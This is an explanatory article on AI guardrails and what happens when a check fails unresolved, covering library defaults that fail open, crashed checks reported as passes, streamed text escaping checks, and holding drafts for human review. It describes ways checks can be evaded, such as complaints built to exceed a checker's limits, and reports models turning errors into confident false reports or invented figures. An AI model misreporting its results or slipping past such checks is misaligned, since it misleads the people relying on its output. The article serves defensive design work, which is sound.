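# Unresolved AI guardrail failures: recording them as audit events and holding the output for human review

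## What is a guardrail, and when is its failure unresolved?

A guardrail is an automatic check on what an AI system receives, writes or proposes to do. It is separate from the model and can stop, change or flag a result before it reaches anyone. Organisations put guardrails around chatbots, drafting tools and other AI software because language models (programs that generate text from patterns in their training data) sometimes invent facts, disclose private information or take steps nobody asked for. When a check fails, the surrounding software often tries to repair the output automatically. If the repair doesn't work, many systems send the output anyway or discard it, and nobody learns that anything went wrong. The alternative is to hold the output, log the failure as an audit event (a structured, lasting record of the check, its result, the output and what happened next), and let a person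 decide what to do.

Suppose an insurer uses a language model to draft 20,000 replies to complaints a day, far more than its staff could read before sending. So the insurer adds a guardrail that checks whether every sum of money in a reply also appears in the customer's claim file. Draft 4711 promises the customer £1,240. That figure isn't in the claim file, so the check fails.

A guardrail's verdict is the result it returns. The insurer's check returns only pass or fail, but other systems use a longer list, such as allow, redact, retry, require approval and deny. After a failing verdict, some systems attempt repair, which means automatically trying to make the output pass by editing it or asking the model again. The insurer's software sends Draft 4711 back to the model with a note that £1,240 is not in the file. The new version still contains £1,240, one paragraph further down, and a second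 attempt fails for the same reason. The disposition is what the system does with the draft next.

Verdict and disposition are easy to confuse because a lot of software uses "block" for both. NVIDIA keeps them apart in NeMo Guardrails, its open-source toolkit. According to NVIDIA's *Rail Outcomes*, a check returns allow, block or transform, along with an optional reason and supporting evidence, such as a score and the threshold it missed. A block doesn't include a refusal message, and other code chooses what the user sees. The toolkit used to accept a bare true or false from a check, with a separate mapping to interpret it. "True" from a safety check could mean that the text was fine, while "true" from a hallucination detector could mean that it wasn't. NVIDIA has since removed the mapping, and passing one now raises an error.

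*Guardrails as Infrastructure* (2026), a proposal for controlling what models do with other software, includes a verdict that asks for approval. In its sample policy a model may work on files inside its own workspace and may not touch paths outside it. Deleting a folder with everything in it requires approval, and the policy redacts anything in the output that looks like an access key. Approval can also depend on a score:

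$$R = w_t \cdot r(\text{tool}) + w_a \cdot r(\text{arguments}) + w_c \cdot r(\text{context})$$

Each *r* is a risk rating for the tool, the model's proposed arguments, or the context, and each *w* is a weight. The action needs approval once *R* reaches a threshold the operator sets.

### Where the checks sit

The insurer's check runs after the model has finished writing. Others run earlier. NVIDIA's *Guardrail Types* distinguishes five places:

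- Input checks run on the user's message before the model receives it, for instance to mask personal data or to catch an attempt to talk the model out of its instructions.
- Retrieval checks run on documents that the system fetches to help the model answer.
- Dialogue checks keep a conversation on a planned path.
- Execution checks run on tool calls, which are the model's requests to other software (look up a policy, cancel an order, issue a refund), and on what the tools return.
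- Output checks run on the finished text.

Input and output checks are the most common. Microsoft's similar list for Foundry, its platform for building AI applications, has four points: user input, tool call, tool response and output. The two tool checks are still in preview and are available only for agents, which are models that work through a task in several steps and call tools as they go.

The insurer could use most of these. An input check could look for instructions hidden in a complaint. A retrieval check could remove pages from another customer's file. If the model could also issue payments, a check before that tool call would probably matter more than any check on the letter, because the call would move money immediately, whereas the letter has no effect until it is sent.

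A check covers only the part of a system where someone put it. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* explains that in the company's toolkit for building agents, input checks run only for the first agent in a chain, and output checks only for the agent that produces the final answer. If the insurer's drafting agent hands its text to a second agent for formatting, an output check on the drafting agent never runs. For such cases, OpenAI advises putting the check next to the tool that causes the side effect.

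### What the checks are made of

*No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) lists the usual components of a guardrail: lists of banned phrases, classifiers, and a second model that judges the first one's output. Where the model can use tools or execute code, there may also be a monitor that looks at every step the model takes and can halt it.

A rule can be as simple as a list of banned phrases, or much more elaborate. *LEANGUARD* (2026) describes rules, written in Lean, for tool calls. Lean is a programming language in which a computer can also check mathematical proofs. Before a call goes through, the rules compare it with a snapshot of the operator's data and a journal of earlier events. Text returned by a tool does not count as evidence, presumably because an attacker could have planted it. One rule allows an agent to change a record only after reading it.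 Another allows a change at most once, even if the agent tries again after an unclear response.

A classifier is a model built only to sort text into categories. Microsoft's guardrails use classifiers to detect risks including hate, sexual content, self-harm and violence, and the customer sets how severe the content must be before they flag it. The second-model approach is more flexible. In OpenAI's worked example, a small agent checks whether the user's message asks for help with maths homework. It returns true or false with its reasoning, and if the result is true, the run stops before the main model starts.

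*Persona Guardrail* (2026) compared four designs for checks on agents: matching a text against stored examples by numerical similarity, asking a language model to classify it, combining these two methods, and using a classifier trained specially for the task. It chose the language model for both input and output because that design best balanced speed, ease of deployment and the ability to handle many different agents.

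Rules have a different advantage after a failure, because people can check how each decision was made. *From Clinical Judgment to Checkable Rules* (2026) tested a rule base that clinicians had written for mental-health chatbots. Anyone can recompute each of its decisions from a named rule and sixteen facts about the conversation, so a person who disagrees can find out whether a fact, the rule, or the rule's clinical meaning was wrong. They can't check a second model's verdict this way. The paper does not claim that rules give safer verdicts in general, and nobody has yet validated the extracted facts against clinical labels. The difference still matters in practice for the insurer, because a colleague can check a finding such as "£1,240 does not appear in the claim file" in a minute.

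### What happens after a failing verdict

Guardrails AI, a widely used Python library for checking model output, is unusually explicit about what can happen after a check fails. Its checks are called validators, and each has a setting for what to do when it fails. Guardrails AI's *Error and Remediation* lists seven options for this setting. The library's *Validator OnFail Actions* illustrates them with a crude validator that bans two words and a model that has just written "damn you!" In the table below, the caller is the part of the application that asked for the output.

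| Setting | What the library does | What the caller receives |
|---|---|---|
| `noop` | Logs the failure and does nothing else | "damn you!", unchanged |
| `exception` | Raises an error | The error, in place of an output |
| `reask` | Sends the model the error message and asks for a new answer | The new answer, if it passes |
| `fix` | Substitutes the validator's own correction | "you!" |
| `filter` | Removes the failing field from structured data | An empty response here; otherwise the remaining fields |
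| `refrain` | Withholds the whole output | An empty response |
| `fix_reask` | Applies the fix, checks again, and asks the model only if the fixed text fails | "you!", which passes the second check |

With `noop`, the unchanged text is returned in a field called `validated_output`, and the only indication that the check failed is a second field, `validation_passed`, which is set to false. In an example from Guardrails AI's *Use on_fail actions*, a sentence containing a name and an email address fails the check, yet the "validated" text is identical to the raw text. A caller therefore has to read both fields to tell whether the text it received passed.

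With `exception`, the caller is less likely to miss the failure. The library raises a `ValidationError`, according to Guardrails AI's *Errors*, and the application must handle it or crash. `exception` replaced `noop` as the default in version 0.6, according to Guardrails AI's upgrade guide. The library's documentation also recommends exceptions for complicated applications, because the developer can then run different code depending on which validators failed.

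The insurer uses `reask`, in which the library writes a new prompt that includes the reason for the failure. According to Guardrails AI's *Guards*, the normal limit is one further attempt per call, and the insurer has raised it to two. Guardrails AI's *Migrating to 0.3.0* states that if the last attempt also fails, the `validated_output` field is empty, `validation_passed` is false, and the invalid text is stored in a field also called `reask`. So after two failed repairs, Draft 4711 still exists, but the caller will find it only by checking the `reask` field.

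`fix` depends on the validator, and some validators don't provide a correction. The one for personal data replaces names and email addresses with placeholders, which works well enough. The correction to "You!" passes the check but leaves a sentence nobody would want to send. Deleting the sum from Draft 4711 would cause the same problem, because the customer would get a letter promising to pay an unspecified amount. `filter` only makes sense for output in separate fields. If the insurer's model filled in a form with a greeting, an explanation and an amount, `filter` would drop the amount and return the rest, whereas `refrain` would return nothing.

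None of the seven settings keeps the output for a person to review, but a developer can add that step with a custom function, which the library also accepts. The function receives the failing text and the validator's report, and its return value replaces the output. It could store the text and return a notice that a colleague will reply.

### Four ways a violation or a check can turn out

The simplest case is a violation that the guardrail finds and the system repairs. If the model's second version of Draft 4711 had offered £1,140, and that figure had been in the claim file, the letter would have gone out. A log may still record the first failure, but nobody has to decide anything further. "Repaired" means only that the check now passes. The offer could still be wrong, since £1,140 could be the excess that the customer owes.

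The guardrail flagged a violation in draft 4711, and the model failed to repair it in its two tries. This is an unresolved failure, meaning a failing verdict that still stands when repair has ended. The draft may still be correct. For example, the file might list a repair bill of £900 and a hire car at £340, and the model might have added them up. The failure would then be a false positive, an acceptable output that a guardrail flags. The rule can't distinguish a false positive from a real violation.

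Sometimes the check itself fails, for example because the claim-file database is offline when the check tries to look up £1,240, or because the lookup takes too long. Mend's *Error handling*, from a software-security company, lists some common causes: a bad configuration, a missing component, a wrong model name, and a network error inside the check. A check can also fail because a supplier shuts down a service it depends on. Guardrails AI's *Migrating to 0.11.0* set 6 August 2026 as the final cutoff for the company's hosted inference service, which ran some validators. An application that still depends on the service can no longer rely on those checks to return a verdict. A check that could not finish also counts as an unresolved failure, because nobody knows whether the draft is good or bad.

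People can act on the difference between a crashed check and a violation only if the software records them separately. OpenAI's guardrails library returns a result with one field for whether a check found a critical failure and another for whether the check failed to run properly. NVIDIA's toolkit added a similar distinction more recently. The *Release Notes* for version 0.24.0 report that one of its engines now distinguishes a policy block from a check that failed to run, and that an unreadable answer from a content-safety model no longer counts as a pass. When a check cannot give a verdict, a system fails open if it lets the output through and fails closed if it stops it.

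The remaining case is a violation that the check misses. In the library's banned-word example, the code looks for "damn" in lower case, so "Damn you!" passes. The insurer's rule would also miss "twelve hundred and forty pounds" if it searched only for digits. When a check misses a violation, it returns a pass, and the log looks the same as it would for a compliant output. The system therefore records no failure and does not repair or hold the output.

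Better engineering can close gaps like these one at a time, but Amer and colleagues prove that for some policies it can never close all of them. For a model that can produce any finite string of text, a guard that blocks every forbidden output and passes every permitted one exists exactly when some algorithm can decide, for any text, whether it breaks the policy. This is because such an algorithm could serve as the guard, and vice versa. If a policy has no such algorithm, every guard for it must be wrong about infinitely many texts, since a programmer could correct a finite number of errors by hand and so produce the algorithm. A guard for such a policy that never lets a forbidden text through must also block infinitely many permitted ones.

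A policy that forbids false statements of arithmetic is of this kind, but a program can exactly compare the figures in a letter with those in a file. The proof doesn't settle whether "The reply must not mislead the customer" can be enforced exactly, though that rule looks closer to the hard cases. The proof relies on outputs of unlimited length, whereas the insurer's letters are short, and Amer and colleagues accept that exact enforcement is possible in principle when length is limited. Their result also gives no error rate for ordinary use. For the insurer, the capital D is probably a better guide to what will go wrong.

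### The three dispositions for Draft 4711

After the second failed repair, the insurer's system has a draft, a failing verdict and a customer waiting for an answer. It can release the draft, which tells the customer that £1,240 is on its way. A system may attach a warning label when it releases a draft. For models, though not for agents, Microsoft offers an "annotate" action alongside "annotate and block". The insurer's system can also discard the draft and send the customer a standard apology or nothing. Or it can hold the text as a flagged draft, which stays unreleased in a review queue until a person decides on it.

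OpenAI's agent toolkit can already pause tool calls this way. The run records that it needs approval and returns its saved state without executing the tool, and the application can resume the same run once someone has approved or rejected the call. A letter needs a similar pause, with the draft held instead of the tool call. If the database was offline and the check never produced a result, the reviewer has the same three options but no failing figure to start from.

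## How do failed outputs get released or lost without anyone noticing?

The insurer can hold Draft 4711 only if some program acts on the failing verdict. The guardrail library, the application that calls it, the web server and the log all sit between the guardrail and the person who should be told about the failure. Even if each works exactly as documented, that person may not find out.

### Failures that the caller has to look up

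Guardrails AI tells developers in its tutorial that they can omit the setting for failed checks because the default is `noop`, which only logs the failure. In older versions, this default lets the failing text through, and nothing in the application's code shows that anyone chose this. Recent versions default to `exception`, so a developer who relied on the tutorial gets an unexpected error, which is at least hard to miss.

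Mend's library also lets violations through by default. According to Mend's *Enforcement*, the call returns a normal response with a list of check results attached, and the application has to search the list for violations. A developer who wants an exception instead must set `suppress_enforcement` to false. If the insurer kept the default and its mailing program read only the text of each response, the program would send Draft 4711 even though the library had correctly reported the violation.

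Log-only settings let a team run a new guardrail on real traffic for a week and count its false positives before allowing it to stop any output. But somebody has to read the count and then change the setting.

### Empty results

The empty response from Guardrails AI's `refrain` setting is `None`, Python's value for "nothing here". Programs also use `None` for many other things, such as a database field nobody has filled in.

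Microsoft's *Content filtering overview* describes a similar result in Azure OpenAI, Microsoft's hosted service for OpenAI's models. When the filter blocks an answer, the service normally returns no text but still sends HTTP status 200, the web's code for a successful request. It marks the response as filtered by setting the `finish_reason` field to `content_filter`. In rare cases it returns part of a long answer, which an application could easily mistake for the whole. If the insurer's mailing program took an empty reply to mean "no reply needed", it would close the complaint, and the customer would never get an answer.

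Language models misread empty results too. *SilentProbe* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) studied commercial APIs, which let one program request data from another. One people-search service found 28,417 people for the job level `vp` and none for `vice_president`, a term it didn't recognise. Both responses had status 200, which indicates success, and no error message. When models working on ordinary tasks met such failures, they recognised the problem in 12% of cases and never repaired it. In 41% they told the user that no such records existed, and in 12% they invented a figure.

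An empty guardrail result is just as ambiguous as these empty search results. Li and colleagues removed the problem in the searches by listing the accepted terms in the service's machine-readable description. The models missed the right term in all 88 attempts before the change and in none of the 89 afterwards. The equivalent for a guardrail would be a separate "withheld" value that the calling program couldn't confuse with "no answer".

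### Crashed checks that look like passes

When a check in Mend's library crashes, the result has `execution_failed` set to true and `enforcement_triggered` set to false. Mend says it doesn't treat an execution error as a safety violation, so the request continues by default, with `raise_guardrail_errors` off. OpenAI's *Quickstart* describes the same setting in OpenAI's guardrails library, also off by default. There, a check that can't run, for instance because its model's name is misspelled, returns `tripwire_triggered=False`. Both companies call this mode "fail-safe", although engineers would usually say the system fails open.

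When a check crashes, OpenAI's result object stores the original error next to the `execution_failed` field. An application has to look for it, though, and the sample code makes that easy to forget. Mend's example loops through the results and prints a line wherever `enforcement_triggered` is true. A developer who copied the loop would find violations but miss every crashed check.

Suppose the insurer adds a second model to judge the tone of its letters and misspells that model's name. Every check crashes, but every result comes back as "not triggered", so 20,000 letters a day go out without the tone check. The insurer's chart of violations drops to zero, which looks like an improvement.

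Azure OpenAI also lets requests complete without filtering if the content filter is down or too slow. The response has status 200 and an ordinary `finish_reason`, and only an error in the `content_filter_results` field shows that the filter never ran. Microsoft advises developers to check for that error.

### A policy verdict filed as a server error

nr-llm is an extension that connects TYPO3, an open-source system for managing websites, to language models. Its developer, Netresearch, publishes its design decisions as short numbered records. Netresearch's *ADR-085* (2026) added guardrails with five verdicts, ranging from allow to deny. It also changed what happens when a model provider has filtered a response. The extension used to silently return whatever was left, even if it was empty. It now raises a denial that other code can catch.

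When a guardrail in nr-llm issues a denial or requires approval, it throws an exception, which interrupts the program until some code handles it. Netresearch's *ADR-086* (18 July 2026) reports that the extension's tool playground, where a user can run a model that calls tools, had specific handlers only for tool calls that needed approval and for exhausted budgets. A guardrail's exception therefore went to the catch-all handler, which returned HTTP status 500, the general code for a server error, and the database recorded the run as a crash.

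The apparent crash hid the guardrail's name, the reason it was triggered, and the fact that a policy was involved at all. Anyone investigating would probably have started with the server or the model provider. Where the guardrail required approval, nobody learned that there was something to approve.

Netresearch fixed this by catching guardrail exceptions before the general handler does. The playground now returns HTTP status 200 with `success: false`, the guardrail's name, its reason, and a status of either `guardrail_blocked` or `guardrail_approval_required`. However, a client that reads only the HTTP code will mistake a refusal for a success.

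The fix also failed to store the verdict in the database, although ADR-086 claimed that it had. Netresearch's *ADR-092* (2026) corrected the claim two days later. The stored record of a run still held only the technical name of an exception, so a policy decision looked the same as an outage at the model provider. Netresearch added a field for the reason a run ended, with seven possible values, including `policy_denied`, `approval_denied` and `provider_failed`. The distinction matters for automatic retries, which may help after an outage but won't change a policy. The field is empty in older records, which Netresearch reads as "unknown".

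ADR-092 also fixed a problem that could cause paused runs to be lost. When a tool call needs approval, the extension saves the run so that it can continue later. If the save failed, the storage code suppressed the error, and the playground could answer "awaiting approval" for a run that nobody could resume. The playground now reports a failure instead.

The extension still loses a text when a guardrail requires approval for it. The exception contains the guardrail's name and reason but not the text, so the extension has nothing to release if someone later approves it. Netresearch records such a run as `approval_denied`, even though nobody has refused approval. In the insurer's case, the failure would be recorded but Draft 4711 would be lost.

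A guardrail can also redact the response a caller sees but leave an unredacted copy in storage. In the first version of nr-llm's pipeline, another component saved the response to a 24-hour cache before the guardrail redacted it. If a model repeated a password or an access key, the caller saw a masked version, but the original stayed in the cache. Netresearch moved the guardrail ahead of the storage step on 19 July, a day after the original decision.

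### Streamed text

Many applications stream a model's answer, sending it in pieces as the model writes so that the user doesn't have to wait. An output check that needs the whole answer then finishes too late to hold it back.

NVIDIA's *Output Rail Streaming* describes how NeMo Guardrails can send text to the user before checking it. A developer has to turn on streaming with output checks, which by default sends each 200-token piece first and checks it afterwards. A token is a word or part of a word. If a check blocks the text, the stream stops with an error message, but the user already has everything up to that point. A short letter could arrive complete before the first check ran. Setting `stream_first` to false makes the check run first, which delays each piece by the time the check takes.

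Other suppliers check output before releasing it by default, although this is slower. OpenAI's library waits for all checks unless the developer turns on streaming, and OpenAI's *Streaming vs Blocking* warns that violating text may appear briefly when streaming is on. Amazon's model-hosting service, Bedrock, checks each piece of output before sending it. It also has a faster mode that checks pieces after sending them, but AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* says this mode can't mask sensitive information.

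In nr-llm, streamed answers used to skip the guardrails because the chain of checks expected a complete response, and nothing recorded that they had gone unscreened. Under ADR-086, the server keeps a copy of the text while sending it. After the stream ends successfully, the server runs the output checks on the copy and logs a warning for any verdict other than allow.

When an answer is streamed and checked only at the end, the server still has a copy to audit, but it can't recall the text from the user, who may have already read it, saved it or acted on it. If the insurer's chat assistant streams a promise to pay £1,240, the check can alert the insurer, and an employee can phone the customer, but only after the promise has been sent.

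The audit also covers only the first 50,000 bytes. Netresearch considers this enough because when a model repeats a secret, it tends to do so close to where it received it. That may be true of access keys, but the audit would miss a wrong sum at the end of a very long answer. If a guardrail breaks during the audit, the failure never turns a delivered stream into an error.

Netresearch's *ADR-088* (2026) went further and masked secrets before they left the server. An access key can be split across two pieces of output, with `sk-abcdef012` at the end of one and the remaining digits at the start of the next, so it might not match the pattern for a key in either piece. The server therefore holds back the last 128 bytes until more text arrives, and searches the original text again with each new piece. It searches the original because a mask such as `sk-***` would break up the pattern and could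 let the rest of the key through. The first version stopped searching after 50 KB and released everything after that unmasked. Netresearch replaced it the next day with a window that moves along the text.

Masking works on a stream because the software can recognise a key from a short stretch of text. A denial applies to the whole answer, and the software has already sent part of the answer by the time it can check the whole. Netresearch therefore accepts that nr-llm can't enforce a denial on streamed text. An organisation that may need to hold an answer for review has to finish checking it before sending any part of it.

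### Eight weeks of silent failures in one system

Product documentation can show that these paths exist, but not how long a failure stays hidden on them. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) measures this in one system, Wu's own personal assistant, which has run continuously since March 2026. The assistant carries out about 40 scheduled jobs, uses eight model providers and sends its results over WhatsApp and Discord. Wu tests it with 4,286 unit tests (small automatic tests of individual pieces of code) and 827 further checks on its configuration and rules.

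Between 9 April and 2 June, Wu documented 22 incidents in which the system failed while every automatic indicator showed normal operation. In at least 28 cases within these incidents, an error signal existed but never reached a person in a usable form. The failures went unnoticed for between 13 hours and 60 days. Wu sorted the incidents by how the error escaped notice.

| Class | How the error escapes notice | Incidents | Example |
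|---|---|---|---|
| A: environment quirks | The code is right, but the operating system behaves differently from the developer's | 1, plus 6 smaller events | A text-processing tool stopped at an invalid character and disabled a monitoring script for 7 days |
| B: wrong design assumptions | The code expects a file layout or format that the live system doesn't have | 4 | A function looked for a file in three wrong places, then ran without its filter for 5 days |
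| C: swallowed or diluted errors | One layer drops the error, or several layers strip away its cause | 5 | The operator saw "HTTP 502: Bad Gateway" but not the used-up quota behind it |
| D: chained fabrication | A model turns bad input into a confident false report | 4 | The assistant reported a crisis at a company that had not had one |
| E: omitted steps and blind instruments | Someone forgets a deployment step, or a diagnostic tool can't see the fault | 8 | Backups to an external drive failed for 60 days |

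Several of these incidents closely match the library defaults. In one from class C, an audit counted checks with the status "fail" but not "error", so it reported that all rules held even though some checks had crashed. In another, an automatic tool inserted the same faulty code into eight jobs. The new validation step crashed in all eight, a guard that failed open skipped it, and every test passed.

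In the 60-day backup failure, the operating system refused both the backup job and the diagnostic tools access to the drive. The tools returned empty results, which were mistakenly recorded as normal. Wu now stores a refusal of access as a separate finding.

Wu found that failures went unnoticed longest when they occurred where parts connect, for example when the list of jobs that should run differed from the list the computer actually ran. Most combinations of parts were untested, although each part had its own tests and none was especially complicated.

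### Errors that become believable reports

Wu calls the failures in class D "fail-plausible". The system turns an internal error into a coherent, fitting and false output. A swallowed error leaves the person with no information, whereas a fail-plausible one gives them a reason to think that all is well with the system. Wu's clearest example began with a single malformed character:

1. A nightly job collected notes for a model to summarise. One note contained a character that the software couldn't encode, so it sent an incomplete request.
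2. The service that passes requests to the models rejected it with an HTTP 400 error.
3. A logging function wrote the error message to the channel that the job used for data. The job stored "HTTP Error 400: Bad JSON" as if it were a summary.
4. A second model call, with instructions to find themes across the summaries, received a batch of these error messages. It wrote an analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis", about a real company that hosts AI models.
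5. The assistant sent the analysis to the user as a routine digest.

Every component worked as programmed. Wu made four changes afterwards and credits most of the effect to a single instruction that sends diagnostic messages to the error channel instead of the data channel.

In another incident, the assistant saved a system alert in the chat history as an ordinary message. Thirty-six minutes later the user asked an unrelated question, and the model replied with invented instructions for changing the computer's security settings. In a third, the model received a list of recent research papers, concluded that the user's own project had been released, and announced it. In the remaining incident, a weekly review failed and a simple backup script, without using a model, sent out leftover headings as though they were the review. A status file recorded that a model had written it.

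Wu blames the surrounding system for these errors, because the models processed the text they were given as they normally do. If that is right, an unresolved guardrail failure can cause further errors well after the original output. Suppose the insurer has a model write a weekly report on complaints, and the text "validation failed" appears where Draft 4711 should be. The report might mention a problem with customers' validation documents, and a manager would have little reason to doubt it.

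### Who noticed, and what the checks prevented

Wu estimates that a person reading the assistant's output eventually noticed about 70% of the silent failures, from clues such as a digest that looked shallow or an analysis that never arrived. Wu then set aside 30 minutes a week to read the output without writing any code, and this continued to find more than the automatic checks did. Automating this reading isn't simple. *Mechanizing the User's Eye* (2026), a follow-up study, reports ten silent failures in the tool meant to do some of it.

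Wu also reviewed the first 15 incidents and found that the system's own audit, as it stood beforehand, would have fully caught none of them and given partial warning of two. In 12 cases, it missed the problem because nobody had thought to check that aspect of the system. Wu later added guards and rated them at least half effective against a repeat in 13 of the 15 cases (87%).

The 0% is less striking than it sounds because the study included only incidents in which the automatic indicators had stayed green. This excluded any failure that the audit had caught in time. The 12 cases that nobody had thought to check for are more informative, since running the existing checks more often wouldn't have found them. The 87% depends on the judgement of the people who built the guards.

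Wu acknowledges other limits to the study. It covers one system with one human operator over eight weeks. Wu classified the incidents with Claude, Anthropic's AI model, which had also helped build the system and draft the paper, and no independent coders checked the classifications. The count omits incidents that were still silent when the study ended, so the longest silence may have been well over 60 days.

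The 70% figure is especially hard to apply to other organisations. Wu suggests it may reflect an unusually attentive operator. Wu was also reading the output of a personal assistant, and could recognise a strange digest at once. The insurer's letters go to customers who have never seen their claim files. A customer who receives an unexpected promise of £1,240 has no obvious reason to report it.

There is broader evidence on one part of Wu's account, the tendency of models to pass on bad results. Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi (2026), in *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures*, found that 11 of 15 public research APIs could return a wrong or incomplete result with no error. They then built a test in which models had to count the records in a catalogue that met two or three conditions. The catalogue sometimes ignored a condition and returned a wrong number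 with status 200. To detect this, the software around the model made extra queries and compared the counts. For two conditions *A* and *B*, the comparison is:

$$N(A \text{ and } B) + N(A \text{ and not } B) = N(A)$$

Suppose a catalogue has 120 samples from mice. If searches for "mouse and female" and "mouse and not female" each return 120, the two counts add up to 240, so the catalogue must have ignored a condition.

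Without any protection, seven open models gave a wrong count in 74.0% of the faulty runs. Warning the models that the result had failed the check reduced this only to 70.1%. The models had processed the warning, since their stated confidence fell and 40% of the wrong answers mentioned the warning. Allowing them to answer "cannot be determined" reduced wrong answers to 18.2% on average, with a range of 0% to 59% across models. When the software withheld the number, only 1.7% of the answers were wrong.

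Dip and colleagues planted the faults themselves, and counts can be checked more exactly than most outputs. The system also rarely found the right number after withholding one. In most of the faulty runs, the user learned only that the system couldn't determine the answer.

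## When a check fails, should the system release the output, discard it or hold it?

Computer security has had a standard answer since 1975, the principle of fail-safe defaults. A system refuses access unless some condition permits it, so it also refuses in any case the designers overlooked. The reason is that people notice wrongful refusals more readily than wrongful access. An employee with a valid key complains the same day if a faulty lock keeps them out, but nobody complains if it admits a stranger, because work carries on as usual. For the insurer, the principle means that no letter is sent until the check has returned a pass, so a crash, a timeout or an unreadable result stops a letter just as a failing verdict does.

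Security catalogues still treat the opposite behaviour, failing open, as a defect. MITRE's *CWE-636*, an entry in a public list of software weaknesses, is titled "Not Failing Securely ('Failing Open')". According to GCVE's *Not Failing Securely ('Failing Open')*, a copy of the entry in another database, the weakness usually arises because developers want a product to keep working with little support, and it can give administrators a false sense of security. OWASP, a non-profit that ranks the main security risks to web applications, includes badly handled errors in its 2025 list, under a category that MITRE's *OWASP Top Ten 2025 Category A10:2025* records as "Mishandling of Exceptional Conditions".

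OpenAI applies the principle to human reviewers as well. For authorised cybersecurity work, where agents test computer systems within an agreed scope, it advises developers to pause ambiguous or high-risk actions for approval. If the review times out or becomes unavailable, the system should fail closed, treating the action as refused. A single wrong action in that field can damage a live system, so the advice doesn't settle what should happen to a late letter.

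Products vary more than the guidance. LiteLLM is a gateway that passes an application's requests to model providers and can run guardrails on the way. In LiteLLM's *[BETA] Generic Guardrail API*, the interface for connecting any outside guardrail, every error blocks the request by default. In LiteLLM's *Gray Swan Cygnal Guardrail*, the plug-in for one security company's detector, the request proceeds by default after a timeout, an error or an unusable score. Fiddler, another supplier, has two switches for its LiteLLM guardrail. The request stops if the gateway can't reach Fiddler's service, but goes through if the service answers and the detector inside it has failed. A developer who set only the first switch could easily believe that every guardrail failure blocks the request.

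### Why an unfinished check should stop the output

If a guardrail fails open, any outage switches it off, just as the misspelled model name switched off the insurer's tone check. Attackers can also cause the failure on purpose, because most checks have a limit on how much they can process or how long they may take. Gray Swan's plug-in, for example, waits 30 seconds by default. Amazon's automated reasoning check translates a reply into logical statements and compares them with written rules. AWS's *Integrate Automated Reasoning checks in your application* explains that the check has a separate result, `tooComplex`, for input that exceeds its limits. If the insurer treated such results as passes, a dishonest customer could get an unchecked reply by writing a long and tangled enough complaint.

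Failing closed matters most when an action has several steps. Secure Code Warrior, a security-training company, advises rolling back the whole transaction if an error occurs partway through, because continuing can create mistakes that nobody can undo. Suppose the insurer's agent records a settlement, issues a payment and then writes to the customer. If the check on the payment crashes, the system must also undo the settlement record.

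An attacker can use this policy against the insurer, though, by sending a message that crashes a shared check and stops everyone's letters. Running the check separately for each message limits the damage to the attacker's own complaint, but it doesn't help with ordinary outages, which are the best evidence against the policy.

### Why an unfinished check should not stop everything

In June 2025 a new quota check caused a Google Cloud outage that also disrupted Spotify, Discord, Shopify and OpenAI. ITPro's *Google pins weekend outage on "unexercised" feature* describes how Google had added the check to Service Control, the system that checks requests against Google's policies. A policy update with blank fields then made Service Control crash repeatedly. Engineers found the cause within ten minutes and began rolling out a fix after 40, but the effects lasted about seven hours. In its incident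 report, which Ventrata reposted for its own customers, Google promised to isolate Service Control's functions and make them fail open, so that requests could continue when a check failed.

Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, had a similar failure that November. An update to its machine-learning bot detector went wrong, and the network had serious trouble delivering traffic for about two hours and ten minutes, according to Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025). A classifier that sorts visitors is similar to one that sorts text. In both outages, the check did far more damage than the problem it was meant to catch would have done in the same time.

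The risk grows with each added check. Suppose the insurer's model is available 99.9% of the time and it must pass five checks, each available 99.5% of the time. If they fail independently and all fail closed, the whole system is available for

$$0.999 \times 0.995^5 \approx 0.974$$

of the time. It would be down for about 37 minutes a day on average, although every part looks reliable on its own.

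False positives are a second reason to release output, even when the check has returned a verdict. In *Azure OpenAI*, a question on Microsoft's support forum, Müller (2025) described a tool that transcribes psychiatric sessions for licensed clinicians. The content filter blocked passages about self-harm, which the clinicians have to document. They needed a different threshold or permission to overrule the verdict. A setting for crashed checks wouldn't have helped, because the filter hadn't crashed.

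The outages are limited evidence about how guardrails on letters should fail. A quota limits how much of a service a customer may use, and an hour of unmetered requests probably costs Google little, whereas a promise of £1,240 is a commitment to a particular person. Cloudflare also didn't adopt failing open as a general rule. In May 2026, after finishing its repairs, Cloudflare said its systems now first fall back on the last configuration that worked, which it calls "fail stale". If that isn't possible, they fail open or closed depending on whether a reduced service is better than none. The bot classifier now fails open if it can't fall back on an earlier configuration.

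The insurer could also fail stale, by checking letters against last night's copy of the claim-file database when the database is offline. The check would wrongly flag sums staff had entered that morning and might pass a figure someone had since removed, but it would still be useful for most letters.

Running a failed check again is cheaper still. LiteLLM can resend a check that timed out or lost its connection, up to five times. The longest possible wait is

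$$\text{timeout} \times (\text{retries} + 1)$$

so a five-second timeout with one retry can add ten seconds. Nobody waiting for a letter would notice, though someone in a live chat might. LiteLLM doesn't resend after a refused connection, because a service that won't accept connections rarely recovers during the same request, and it never resends after a "blocked" verdict.

For the remaining cases, LiteLLM advises operators to ignore guardrail errors only if availability and operational needs outweigh security. It logs every resulting bypass at its "critical" level, with the call and trace IDs, so that operators can set an alert and count the bypasses. This addresses the complaint that nobody notices when a guardrail fails open, but not the complaint about attackers, who can act before anyone reads the alert.

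### What holding adds, and what it costs

The insurer can hold Draft 4711 rather than release or discard it because a letter can wait, whereas a quota check has to let a request through or refuse it at once.

A rough comparison of costs shows when this is worth doing. Let *p* be the probability that a flagged draft is really wrong and *L* the loss from sending a wrong one. *D* is the cost of leaving the complaint unanswered. *H* is the cost of holding a draft, including the reviewer's time, and *m* is the share of wrong drafts that reviewers approve by mistake. The expected costs are:

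$$C_{\text{release}} = pL \qquad C_{\text{discard}} = D \qquad C_{\text{hold}} = H + pmL$$

The case for holding depends heavily on how well reviewers catch errors. Suppose 30% of the drafts flagged for an unknown sum are wrong, and releasing a wrong one costs £1,240. Suppose also that an unanswered complaint costs £60 in repeat calls and staff time, and that holding a draft costs £5 before counting any errors reviewers miss. Releasing a flagged draft then costs £372 on average, and discarding it costs £60. Holding it costs £23.60 on average if reviewers miss 5% of the wrong drafts. If they miss 20%, holding costs £79.40, and the insurer would do better to discard the draft and send an apology.

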